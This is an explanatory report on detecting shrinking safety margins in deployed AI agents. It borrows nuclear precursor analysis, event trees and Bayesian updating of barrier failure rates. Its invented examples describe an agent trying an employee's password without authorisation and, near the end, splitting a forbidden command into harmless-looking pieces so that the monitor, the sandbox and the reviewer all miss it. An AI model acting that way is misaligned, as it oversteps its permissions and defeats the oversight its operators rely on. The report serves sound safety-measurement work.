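# Detecting shrinking safety margins in deployed AI systems from precursor events and changing conditions

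## What does it mean for a safety margin to shrink?

A safety margin is how much more would have to go wrong before a system causes harm. Engineers worry about it most in systems that rarely have accidents, such as nuclear reactors and chemical plants, because operators cannot learn how safe these systems are by counting accidents. Operators instead look at smaller events, such as a pump that did not start or a leak that a second valve contained. They use these events to estimate how likely a serious accident is, and they revise the estimate while the plant runs.

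The same methods might work for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most naturally for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running code, browsing the web or operating other software. Developers put safeguards around agents because they can do damage during ordinary work. Those safeguards can weaken for some time before anyone gets hurt.

### The terms, in one example

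Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a piece of software. The agent needs a server it doesn't have access to, finds an employee's password in a file, and tries to log in with it without authorisation. A monitor, which is a second model that checks the agent's commands for suspicious activity, raises no alarm. The login fails only because the agent is running in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no route to the server. The attempt does no harm, but only one of the two safeguards the company was relying on worked.

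Most of the vocabulary for this comes from nuclear power. The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a hazard as anything that could cause an undesired event or condition that leads to equipment damage. An earthquake is a hazard. The initiating event is the first departure from normal operation, such as a loss of cooling water after the earthquake breaks a pipe, and the plant must then respond to it. In the software company, the hazard is a capable agent with access to passwords it should not use, and the initiating event is the attempted login.

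A barrier is anything that can stop the sequence before it causes harm. In a reactor, barriers are often physical, such as the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the primary cooling system and the containment building. The term also covers the monitors, sandboxes and human reviewers used with an AI agent. Nuclear regulators want several barriers in a row so that safety doesn't depend entirely on any one of them, however robust.

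A precursor is an observed event that is part of an accident sequence and would have led to the accident if more had gone wrong. The attempted login is both a precursor and a near miss, because an initiating event occurred and the company narrowly escaped harm. Some precursors are not near misses. For example, if an engineer finds that the monitor has been offline for a week, and no agent tried anything in that week, a barrier was missing but nothing tested the remaining ones.

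A safety margin needs a unit. Seismic engineers sometimes express theirs as the strongest shaking at which they are 95% confident that a component's chance of failing is 5% or less. AI agents face no comparable single physical load, so a more workable measure is the probability that all the remaining barriers fail. The margin shrinks as that probability rises.

"Shrinking" can then mean two things. During the attempted login, the margin shrank for a moment because one of two barriers had already failed. The margin may also be smaller on every other day than the company believed, if the miss is a sign that the monitor fails more often than its designers thought. Most of the difficulty is in making that second inference from a single event.

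### How an event tree combines the barriers

An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at each barrier, based on whether the barrier holds or fails. In the NRC's example, the initiating event is a parachute jump. If the main chute opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, the outcome depends on the reserve chute, and if that fails too, the jumper is a casualty. Probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method of nuclear safety analysis, joins many such trees and assigns a probability to each branch.

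The agent's tree has the same shape. With invented numbers, let the monitor miss one attempt in ten, and let the sandbox fail to contain one in fifty of the attempts that the monitor has missed:

| Monitor | Sandbox | Outcome | Probability, given an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the attempt | Not needed | No harm | 0.9 |
| Misses it | Holds | Near miss | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 |
| Misses it | Fails | Harm | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 |

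At the moment of the attempt, the chance of harm is one in 500. Once the monitor has missed the attempt, the chance rises to one in 50. The second figure is the conditional accident probability, which is the probability that the event would have ended in the accident, given what had already failed. The NRC calculates this probability for events at American reactors.

The expected number of accidents also depends on how often agents make such attempts. If they make 20 in every million tasks, the expected number of harmful events is 20 × 0.002, or 0.04 per million tasks. Risk can therefore grow while the margin stays the same, because attempts become more frequent.

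The multiplication is correct only if each probability is conditional on the failures before it. The chance that both barriers fail is P(monitor fails) × P(sandbox fails | monitor has failed), where the bar means "given that". An easy mistake is to use the sandbox's overall failure rate as the second term. Suppose testers run the same large set of attempts against each barrier separately, and the monitor misses 10% of them while the sandbox fails on 2%. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail on 0.2% of attempts. If the monitor misses every attempt that defeats the sandbox, both fail on 2%, which is ten times as many, even though the two test scores are the same.

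Nuclear reactors have the same problem. Bad fuel oil can stop two emergency diesel generators at once, which the NRC calls a common-cause failure because one shared cause disables several components. Components can also depend directly on each other. Electric cooling pumps stop when the generators that power them stop, even if the pumps themselves work. The agent's barriers could fail together in either way. The same engineers might build the monitor and the sandbox from one list of dangerous commands, so both would miss any command left off the list. Or the sandbox might cut the network connection only when the monitor raises an alarm, which would leave the company with closer to one barrier than two.

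### How evidence revises the numbers

The probabilities in a tree are estimates, and operating the system keeps producing evidence about them. Analysts usually use Bayesian updating to revise the estimates. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about an unknown quantity before seeing the new data, and combine it with the data to get a posterior, which expresses what they should believe afterwards. The NRC recommends this method when there are too few events for the ratio of failures to trials to be reliable.

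Two forms of Bayesian updating are enough for most event tree calculations. Both work by adding counts, because the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. The *Handbook of Bayesian reliability estimation methods* covers both, using failure data from nuclear reactor components as examples.

The beta distribution describes the chance that a barrier fails when something calls on it. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). Loosely, a counts failures and b counts successes. After n further demands with x failures, the rule is:

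Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

Suppose a monitor's miss rate has a Beta(1, 9) prior, with a mean of 10%. If the monitor misses two of the next five attempts, the posterior is Beta(3, 12), with a mean of 20%.

How far the estimate moves depends on how much evidence the prior represents. The documentation for Idaho National Laboratory's reliability software uses Beta(5.2, 160.1) as an example. This prior has a mean of about 3.1% and roughly the weight of 165 earlier demands, so two failures in five would raise the estimate only to about 4.2%. The documentation also shows Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, which analysts use when they have almost no prior information. With that prior, the same two failures in five would give an estimate of about 42%. Because the same data can produce such different estimates, anyone who reports a posterior for a new AI monitor should also report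 the prior.

The gamma distribution does the same work for the rate of events. Here the denominator is exposure, the amount of operation in which an event could have occurred: tasks for an agent, miles for a car, reactor-years for a power plant. The parameter α behaves like a count of events and β like an amount of exposure, and the mean rate is α / β. After x events in a further exposure t:

Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + x, β + t).

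A Gamma(2, 100,000 tasks) prior on the attempt rate has a mean of 20 attempts per million tasks. If agents make five attempts in the next 100,000 tasks, the posterior is Gamma(7, 200,000 tasks), with a mean of 35 per million.

Nuclear practice uses similar priors, but bases them on a long industrial record. NRC course material gives Gamma(1.58, 43.96 reactor-critical years) for a plant losing its outside power supply, or about one loss per 28 years of running. It gives Beta(0.957, 190) for a component failing to start on demand, or about one failure in 200 demands. For a newly built AI monitor, there is no comparable record from older monitors on which to base such priors.

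In the two agent examples combined, the company saw five attempts over 100,000 tasks. The monitor missed two of them, and the sandbox contained both. If the sandbox's failure probability starts at Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 2%, these two successes lower the mean to 1.9%. The expected number of harmful events still more than triples, from 0.04 to about 0.13 per million tasks, although no accident has happened. Some of the rise comes from more frequent attempts and some from a weaker monitor, and a company would want to know how much each contributes because the remedies differ.

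If analysts use the same data to estimate two of the probabilities in a sequence, the errors in the two estimates move together. The NRC warns that multiplying the averages without accounting for this correlation makes the calculated average risk too low. The updating rules also assume that the old and new demands are alike. Reactor analysts usually assume a constant failure rate, which describes the long middle stretch of a component's life between early defects and final wear. Software does not wear out in that way, but an AI system may change a good deal within a month.

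### Static and dynamic assessment

A developer that tests a model before release and fills in an event tree has made a static assessment. The assessment describes one model, with one set of tools and safeguards, on one date.

Villa, Paltrinieri and Cozzani (2015) argue in *Overview on Dynamic Approaches to Risk Management in Process Facilities* that conventional risk analysis of chemical plants considers only major accidents. It leaves out near misses, early faults, new knowledge and changes to the plant, all of which are needed for an up-to-date picture of risk. Dynamic risk assessment includes them. Analysts begin with the conventional steps, use live plant data to estimate event probabilities, revise those probabilities by Bayesian updating as events occur, recalculate the risk, and repeat.

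Better probabilities do not help if the diagram omits the accident scenario that matters. Villa and colleagues describe a procedure called DyPASI, in which analysts search databases for early warnings of accident types that the original study overlooked, then add those scenarios and suitable barriers to the diagram. Another technique, the Risk Barometer, tracks the condition of barriers without waiting for one to fail. Their example is an offshore oil system where sand wears away the equipment. Technical and operational indicators determine a score for each barrier, and the estimated risk of a leak changes with the scores. Experts decide how much each indicator counts, so the estimate depends on their judgement even though it updates by the minute.

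Villa and colleagues seem to go too far in considering these methods proven. Several of the applications they cite are reconstructions of well-known disasters, including the explosions at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield oil depot, and the analysts already knew the outcomes. Such a study can show that there were warnings and that the method would have responded to them. It provides much less evidence about how many false alarms the method would raise at a plant where no accident was imminent.

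Here, "dynamic risk assessment" has its process-industry meaning of risk estimates that people revise during operation as they observe events and conditions. In nuclear power, "dynamic" assessment usually means a model that simulates how an accident unfolds over time, and the NRC uses "living" for an assessment that analysts keep up to date with the actual plant.

### What changes after release

An AI system in use offers plenty to keep up with. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

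| What changes | Example | Effect on the event tree |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers submit long contracts, where testers used short emails | Attempts may become more frequent, and the monitor may miss more of them |
| Users | A tool for programmers spreads to people who cannot check its work | Human review becomes a weaker barrier |
| Scale of use | The number of tasks per day grows tenfold | Every probability stays the same, but expected accidents grow tenfold |
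| Model version | The developer swaps in a new model under the same product name | Any number may move, in either direction |
| Tools and permissions | The agent gains access to email or payments | New branches appear, and the worst outcome gets worse |
| Attackers | Someone publishes a prompt that slips past the monitor | The miss rate jumps, for every user at once |
| Safeguards | An engineer raises the alarm threshold to cut false alarms, or tired reviewers approve without reading | Barriers fail more often, and perhaps together |

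Distribution shift is a change in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Many shifts do no damage. A shift is harmful if it raises the system's rate of error or harm above a tolerance stated in advance.

Scale is easy to overlook because it raises the expected number of harmful events without changing the margin. At the original rate of 0.04 harmful events per million tasks, a company that runs a million tasks a month should expect one in about two years. With the same model and barriers, a company that runs 50 million tasks a month should expect two a month.

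Much of this can happen before any customer sees the model. A developer's staff may use a new system on the company's own code and computers, perhaps with wider permissions than outside users would get, so "deployed" here includes use inside the company that built the system. Tests and training runs are different because testers may deliberately provoke an attempt or switch off a barrier. Events in these settings can still reveal a weak barrier, but they belong to a different exposure and often to a different tree, so this report labels each one "test" or "training".

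## How is a near miss turned into a probability of an accident?

Since 1979, the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has calculated the conditional probability that a real event would lead to core damage, an accident that happens when too little cooling reaches a reactor's fuel. Analysts get this probability by entering the event into a mathematical model of the plant.

### Three Mile Island and the event before it

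In 1975 the NRC completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. A committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study and in 1978 advised the NRC to make more use of operating data. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the Lewis Committee wanted analysts to apply the study's kind of analysis to potentially significant precursors as they occurred.

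One such precursor had already happened on 24 September 1977, when a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that fed water to a steam generator, which draws heat out of the reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. The operators closed a backup valve before the core was damaged. Operators of similar plants got no effective warning, and on 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there thought the cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

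The NRC set up the precursor programme that summer. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, thinks the timing was unfortunate because people urgently wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same accident. The programme therefore concentrated on scoring individual events and neglected another useful task, ranking types of precursor by how often they occur.

Analysts later put the 1977 event's chance of core damage at about one in 1,000, the lowest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored four in ten. A score depends partly on how likely the model assumes operators are to respond correctly, and at Three Mile Island they did not. Anyone who had looked only at the highest scores would have paid little attention to the event that best foreshadowed that accident.

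### Which events get a calculation

The analysis starts with licensee event reports, which American nuclear plants must by law file with the NRC when a safety function fails or degrades, or when the plant departs from the terms of its licence. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant, and Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute" because they would notice an omission and the penalties are severe.

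Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports first. A report passes if it describes an emergency shutdown with complications, an event that could start an accident sequence (such as a loss of outside power or a coolant leak), or the loss of a safety function in an important system. Reviewers can also keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, and they keep events for which the plant's own analysts estimated the probability of core damage at one in a million or more. About 85% of reports meet none of these criteria.

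An analyst then looks more closely at the rest, and can often dismiss one with a rough calculation based on pessimistic assumptions. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, for example, staff found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system, but an engineering evaluation showed that the system would still have worked. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve while the duplicate equipment was out for maintenance, which left the plant without either set of equipment for four minutes. Inspectors rated the lapse as having very low safety significance, and the programme dropped it. That seems a fair judgement of the risk during those four minutes, but the mistake counts as much as one that went unnoticed for a week when estimating how often operators close the wrong valve.

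### Entering the event into the model

The events that remain get a detailed analysis. The NRC has a computer model of each plant, built from event trees and fault trees. A fault tree breaks the failure of one barrier down into the smaller failures that could cause it, such as a pump that will not start or an operator who misses a step. The analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Analysts establish what happened, what state the plant was in, and which branches of the model the event touches. If the model has no suitable branch, they add one.
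2. They set the probability of whatever failed to one. If something was only degraded, they raise its failure probability without going all the way to one.
3. They leave everything else at its usual failure probability, including equipment that worked during the event, because it might have failed.
4. They recalculate the chance of core damage, first without any repairs by the crew and then with the repairs or workarounds that the crew could realistically have managed.
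5. They test how much the result depends on doubtful assumptions. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment before publication.

The second step is harder than it looks when a common-cause failure could affect several copies of the same component. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, handle this with a number called β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables its duplicates too:

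probability of a shared failure = β × total failure probability of one component.

The values used for β, the fraction of a pump's failures that come from a shared cause, range from 2% to 20%. Suppose β is 10% and a pump fails once in 1,000 demands. Before the event, the chance that a shared cause stops all the pumps is one in 10,000. Once one pump has failed from a cause that could also affect the others, the calculation sets that pump's failure probability to one, and the chance of a shared failure rises to one in ten. Deciding whether a cause could be shared may therefore matter more than anything else in the calculation.

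This method works only if the event fits the model. The earliest models were two generic sets of event trees, one for each main type of American reactor, and covered only four initiating events. Sattison reports that analysts scored 28 precursors in 1990 but set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information. By 1994 the NRC had 75 plant-specific models, and in 1997 analysts set aside no such events. He regards an event that analysts cannot map onto the model as a sign that the model may be inadequate. AI developers have no standard model of this kind, so they would start with less than the NRC had in 1979.

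### Two kinds of event and two formulas

If an initiating event has occurred, analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability (CCDP). They set the probability of that initiating event to one and the probability of every other initiating event to zero, and the model gives the answer directly:

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the observed failures).

Often nothing has happened except that a piece of safety equipment was out of order. The danger then depends on how long the fault lasted, because an initiating event could have arrived at any point in that time. With the equipment marked as failed, the model gives a raised yearly frequency of core damage, which Ayoub and colleagues write as CCDF. They compare it with the plant's normal frequency, CDF₀, over the duration T:

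ΔCDP = (1 − e^(−CCDF × T)) − (1 − e^(−CDF₀ × T)).

ΔCDP is the increase in core damage probability. The frequencies are so small that the formula reduces to a simple product:

ΔCDP ≈ (CCDF − CDF₀) × T.

If a reactor shuts down in an emergency while some of its equipment is degraded, analysts calculate both measures and report the higher one.

An event counts as a precursor if either measure reaches one in a million. It is an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" precursor at one in 1,000. The NRC must report significant precursors to Congress.

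The lowest threshold has an exception for initiating events. Since 1988 the NRC has wanted to keep routine shutdowns out of the count, so it compares each event with a standard mishap at the same plant, in which the plant permanently loses its main feedwater or its condenser. If that mishap scores above one in a million, its score becomes the plant's threshold for initiating events. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana scored 6 in a million, but it was not a precursor because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas 1 that July counted as a precursor with a score of 4 in a million. Because the threshold varies between plants, the number of precursors in a year is not quite a count of events above a fixed level of risk.

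Ayoub and colleagues work through an example of each measure. They built generic models of the two main reactor types so researchers without access to a plant's own model could score events to within an order of magnitude.

**A pump out for a month.** The plant is a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under pressure and makes steam in separate steam generators. It has three auxiliary pumps to feed those generators if the main supply fails. The one that runs on steam is broken for a month, and nothing else goes wrong. The model puts core damage at 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year without the pump and 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ with it, so:

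ΔCDP ≈ (7.4 − 3.9) × 10⁻⁵ × 1/12 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶.

The result, 2.9 in a million, makes the fault a precursor. Because the increase is proportional to how long the fault lasts, it would have stayed below the threshold if the plant had repaired the pump within about ten days. The fault would have to last more than 28 years to count as a significant precursor.

**A power cut with a broken generator.** A boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself, loses outside power. One of its two emergency diesel generators fails, though the crew may be able to restart it. The CCDP is 1.3 × 10⁻³, or 1.3 in 1,000, which makes the event a significant precursor and about 450 times as serious as the missing pump.

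Much of the gap comes from whether the initiating event, a loss of outside power, has already happened. In the data, a plant loses outside power about once in 32 years, so a month-long fault will probably pass without a power cut. In the second example, the power cut has happened, so the model no longer lowers the accident probability to account for how rare power cuts are.

Both results are averages over wide distributions, and the second is probably too high. Ayoub and colleagues report very good agreement between their models and published plant studies. This is right for the pressurised-water model. For the boiling-water model, their central 90% range for yearly core damage frequency is 1.8 to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Two of the three published figures they compare it with are below that range, and the third is only just inside it. They say their estimates are fairly conservative, because they usually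 assume that crews cannot repair failed equipment.

### Faults that overlap

Two faults at the same time can be much worse than the same faults a few months apart. The NRC calls these overlaps "windowed" events. In one of its examples, an auxiliary feedwater pump and a pump that removes leftover heat from the reactor are each out of service for three months, and the outages overlap by six weeks. Analysts score the outages together for those six weeks and separately for the remaining time.

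In an invented example, the normal core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, rising to 6 × 10⁻⁵ if one pump is unavailable and 50 × 10⁻⁵ if both are. An analyst who treated the faults as unrelated would calculate an added core damage probability of 5 in a million for each, or 10 in a million in total. Counting the overlap raises the total to about 62 in a million, with more than nine-tenths of it coming from the six weeks when both pumps were unavailable.

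Overlaps are easy to miss because plants often discover faults late. If a diesel generator fails its monthly test, analysts may conclude that it had been unable to work since the last successful test. They then have to check whether the other generator was in maintenance at any point during that time. A fault found later can also change the score of an event that seemed to go well. In another of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down with everything apparently working, and 20 days later a backup cooling pump fails a test. The pump would also have failed during the shutdown if it had been needed.

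The NRC can miss overlaps. Analysts look back through a plant's reports for at most a year. Plants don't usually have to file a report when one of several duplicate components fails, although some of these failures appear in inspection reports. The NRC doesn't redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlap, though it looks for overlaps when it analyses the later event.

### Davis-Besse again, and the record since

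The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list involved several faults at once. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that coolant leaking through cracked nozzles had corroded the steel head of the reactor vessel. If the head had given way, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the plant would have had to collect it in a sump and pump it back in. But debris could have clogged the sump's screens, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating the water. The NRC scored the combination of faults at 6 in 1,000.

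Seven of the significant precursors on the list occurred at Davis-Besse, three of them in the last four months of 1977. Scores from different decades are only loosely comparable, because the NRC has changed its models and its selection rules. For that reason, Sattison warned against inferring overall risk trends from the reports up to 1997. Still, this many precursors at one plant should have been a reason to look at how it was run.

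Recent years have had fewer precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 licensee reports. Screening removed 141, and the programme identified ten precursors, including one from an inspection that had no associated licensee report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two were classed as "important" and none as "significant". The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. For the 2025 fiscal year, the NRC found no event at a commercial nuclear plant that met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". It reports abnormal occurrences and significant precursors to Congress in the same report, so there were probably no significant precursors that year either.

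The NRC finds no statistically significant trend over the decade in the rate of all precursors, and a decrease for boiling-water reactors. It takes the lack of any significant increase as a sign that plant owners are managing risk effectively. This conclusion seems too strong, because with about seven precursors a year, a statistical test would detect only a large change.

Diesel generators, for example, produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the decade, which ties the record from 1990 to 1992, yet the trend test for the whole decade finds no trend. In 2024, six of the ten precursors were faults in diesel generators or their supporting equipment that lasted from 93 to 274 days. The real increase may be smaller than the count suggests, because analysts assess each reactor separately, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. One faulty generator at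 Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, accounts for two of the six.

### Can the probabilities be added up?

It is tempting to go from scores for single events to an estimate of how often accidents happen. If the scores are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the plants ran for T reactor-years in total, the obvious estimate is:

accident frequency = (p₁ + p₂ + …) / T.

In the first precursor report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) found 169 precursors in about 19,400 licensee reports from 1969 to 1979. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every four years.

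The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded that the figure was thirty times too high, according to a letter that the NRC received in 1983. It reasonably objected that the event trees were too crude to reflect the equipment that plants actually had. But it also counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowers the estimated rate even if plants became no safer. It also counted the benefit of repairs that plants made after Three Mile Island, which belong in a forecast but could not have reduced the risk in the 1970s. An estimate from the precursors of 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, a fourteenfold drop that Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures.

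A more basic objection is that adding the scores counts the same risk more than once. In the example of the software agent, the monitor misses one unauthorised attempt in ten and the sandbox fails to contain one in fifty of those, so the company should expect two harmful events in 1,000 attempts. The monitor will miss about 100 attempts, each with a conditional accident probability of 0.02, and these scores alone add up to two. But under the NRC's rules, equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, so each of the 900 attempts that the monitor stopped also gets a score of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Those add another 1.8, which brings the sum to 3.8, nearly twice the expected number.

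The same thing happens with reactors. When South Texas 1 lost outside power, its score included the chance that the diesel generators would fail. When a generator at FitzPatrick in New York was faulty for 195 days, its score included the chance that the plant would lose outside power. An industry-wide sum therefore counts the combination of a power cut and failed generators twice, once from the power cuts and again from the broken generators. This makes the sum too high, while the thresholds make it too low by leaving out many small risks, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

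Statisticians have proposed other ways to combine the scores. In *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, analysts at Los Alamos National Laboratory used the events of 1990 to 1993 to compare the simple sum with methods from Bier, from Abramson, and from Cooke and Goossens. The analysts took it as known that the sum is biased upward in theory, and wanted to see how much the bias mattered in practice. Their comparison could show how much the methods disagree but not which was most accurate, because nobody knows the true frequency of core damage.

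A Bayesian calculation avoids the problem differently. Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, split the probability of a core melt into the probability of a precursor and the probability that the rest of the system then fails. He took his prior from the Reactor Safety Study and updated it with the number of precursors and the absence, so far, of a core melt. For reasonable choices of parameters, the estimated probability of a melt fell by a factor of two to four. The estimate can fall because a long run of precursors without an accident is evidence that the remaining barriers are good.

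Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, later set out a Bayesian framework for estimating yearly core damage frequencies from the programme's results. The general idea is to use each observation once, as evidence about one branch of the tree, and to multiply the branch probabilities only afterwards. In the agent example, the monitor's Beta(1, 9) prior becomes Beta(101, 909) after 100 misses in 1,000 attempts, with a mean of 10%. If the sandbox fails on two of those 100, its Beta(1, 49) prior becomes Beta(3, 147), with a mean of 2%. The product is 0.002 per attempt, which matches the two harmful events in 1,000 attempts. The 900 attempts that the monitor stopped now lower the estimated risk, whereas each of them raised it in the simple sum.

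This still leaves the problem of barriers that fail together, which affects the scores of single events as much as any total. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (Bier and Yi, 1995) addresses this problem. The NRC still publishes something close to a total, an index of the yearly risk from all precursors. Over the decade to 2024, the two important precursors made up about 65% of that risk and the other 72 made up the rest, so a single event at one plant can change the index more than years of smaller faults.

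## How do accumulating precursors change the risk estimate?

A precursor's score describes how close that event came to an accident. A series of precursors also gives evidence of how well the barriers work, because each event tests at least some of them. In 2006, the chemical engineers Meel and Seider published a method for using this evidence. Villa and colleagues consider it the first full dynamic risk assessment for process plants.

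### From counts to a new estimate

Meel and Seider start with an event tree in which every barrier has a prior for its failure probability. While the plant runs, staff record how each abnormal event ended. Only one path through the tree leads to each ending, so analysts can tell which barriers held and which failed. They add the counts of each to the priors, then multiply the updated average probabilities along each path to get a new accident probability.

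*Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory* (Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt, 2009) applied the idea to a storage tank of highly hazardous chemicals. Over the tank's lifetime, its estimate of how often the system fails diverged substantially from the conventional one. Kalantarnia's master's thesis, *Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory* (2009), also assigned a dollar loss to each possible outcome, so it reports risk as expected loss.

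In an invented example, a company runs an AI agent behind a monitor, a sandbox and a human reviewer, and expects about 20 unauthorised attempts a month. One month there are 40. The monitor misses six, the sandbox fails on two of those, and the reviewer stops both.

| Quantity | Prior | Mean | Month's data | Posterior | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | Gamma(20, 1) | 20 | 40 in one month | Gamma(60, 2) | 30 |
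| Monitor misses an attempt | Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 6 of 40 | Beta(7, 53) | 0.117 |
| Sandbox fails, given a miss | Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | Beta(3, 13) | 0.188 |
| Reviewer fails, given both | Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 0 of 2 | Beta(1, 6) | 0.143 |

The estimated chance of harm per attempt is the product of the three failure probabilities:

before: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001

after: 7/60 × 3/16 × 1/7 = 0.003125.

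Multiplying by the attempt rate gives the expected number of harmful events per month:

before: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02

after: 30 × 0.003125 ≈ 0.094.

No harm occurred, but the company should now expect a harmful event about every 11 months instead of every 50. The extra attempts multiply the estimated rate of harmful events by 1.5, the monitor's record multiplies it by 2.3, and the sandbox's record multiplies it by 1.9. The reviewer's two successes multiply it by 0.7.

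The number of attempts matters less to the risk estimate than how far they got, so a burst of attempts can lower the estimate. If the monitor had stopped all 40, its average failure probability would have dropped to one in 60, and the expected number of harmful events would have halved to 0.01 a month.

The last barrier, the reviewer, gets the fewest tests. It saw only two attempts, while its prior has the weight of five attempts, so the estimate for the reviewer is still mostly an assumption. This makes the total very uncertain. If the four posteriors are treated as independent, the total's standard deviation is about 0.12, which is larger than the estimate of 0.094. The company has good reason to inspect the monitor and the sandbox, but it should not present 0.094 as a measurement.

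*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applies the same kind of updating to a system with machine-learned perception, where the accident is running off the side of a runway. In its numerical example, the updated risk can exceed the target level of safety before anyone has observed an effect on safety. The paper treats this as a sign of "practical drift", in which operation moves away from the approved baseline.

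### Five years of an oil separator

One of Kalantarnia's case studies is a separator on an offshore platform, a vessel that separates crude oil from gas. The accident sequence begins when too much fluid flows in. The event tree branches on whether each of ten devices works or fails, from the flow controller to the emergency shutdown system, and has 43 possible outcomes. In the worst, the vessel bursts and the escaping vapour burns as a fireball.

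The data cover 280 abnormal events over five years, none of which ended in a release. But the expected loss from a release rose from about half a cent to $34.50 per excess flow, passing the thesis's acceptable limit of $1 in the second year. The figures imply a loss of $3 million per release, so the chance of a release after an excess flow rose from 1.6 in a billion to about 11 in a million.

The temperature controller accounts for part of the rise. It failed on 95 of 153 demands (62%), against a prior average of 2%. The emergency shutdown system, the last barrier, worked on all 43 demands, which lowered its estimated failure probability from 20% to about 4%. That improvement was far too small to offset the failures of the earlier barriers.

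Much of the rise in the separator's estimated risk looks like a correction to priors that were too optimistic. Kalantarnia concludes that the separator was degrading, but the counts don't show this. The temperature controller failed at about the same rate in the first year (23 of 35 demands, or 66%) as in the fifth (16 of 23, or 70%), yet its estimated failure probability rose from 6% after one year to 16% after five. The prior has the weight of 500 demands, so the estimate climbs slowly towards the observed failure rate. Abnormal events fell from 66 in the first year to 42 in the fifth.

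The same thing happens in the invented example. If the second month has the same counts as the first, the expected number of harmful events rises again, from 0.094 to about 0.109 a month, although neither the agent nor its barriers have changed. A rising estimate is a good reason to worry about the level of risk, but it doesn't show that the system is getting worse. To find that out, an analyst has to compare recent failures with earlier ones, and perhaps give the older data less weight.

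The safety relief valve shows a different problem. Its prior is Beta(80, 53,253), which has a mean of 0.15% and carries as much weight as more than 53,000 observed demands. By the thesis's counts, the valve then failed on 84 of 119 demands, yet the updated estimate is only 0.3%. That estimate is not credible for a valve that failed about 70% of the time. Either the prior describes some other valve or the counts are wrong, but Bayesian updating averages the prior and the data regardless. Analysts should check whether the new data are at all plausible under the prior before combining them.

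There is reason to doubt the counts, which came from "safety expert feedback", with no mention of plant logs. The thesis also bases its forecast of future excess flows on only two in the five years, which is hard to reconcile with 280 passes through a tree that begins with an excess flow. The case study usefully demonstrates the arithmetic but gives very little evidence of how dangerous a real separator is.

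Other researchers have looked for better inputs. Meel and Seider relied on expert knowledge for their priors, but *Chemical Process Simulation for Dynamic Risk Analysis* (Moskowitz and Seider) builds them by simulating a chemical reactor many times. The resulting priors and posteriors have smaller variances. This is an improvement only if the simulation is accurate, because a narrow prior takes a lot of data to shift. *Risk assessment of chemical process considering dynamic probability of near misses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) updates its probabilities from accumulated data on flow, liquid level, pressure and temperature in styrene production. Instruments can log these data even if nobody files a report.

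### When barriers fail together

If the company in the invented example measured its 5%, 10% and 20% failure rates in separate tests of the barriers, all three could fail together on as many as 5% of attempts, fifty times the 0.1% it calculated.

Suppose that 1% of attempts have a disguise that defeats every barrier. For instance, the agent might split a forbidden command into pieces that each look harmless. On all other attempts the barriers fail independently and slightly less often, so that their overall failure rates are still 5%, 10% and 20%. Then:

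P(all three fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 × 0.0909 × 0.1919 ≈ 0.0107.

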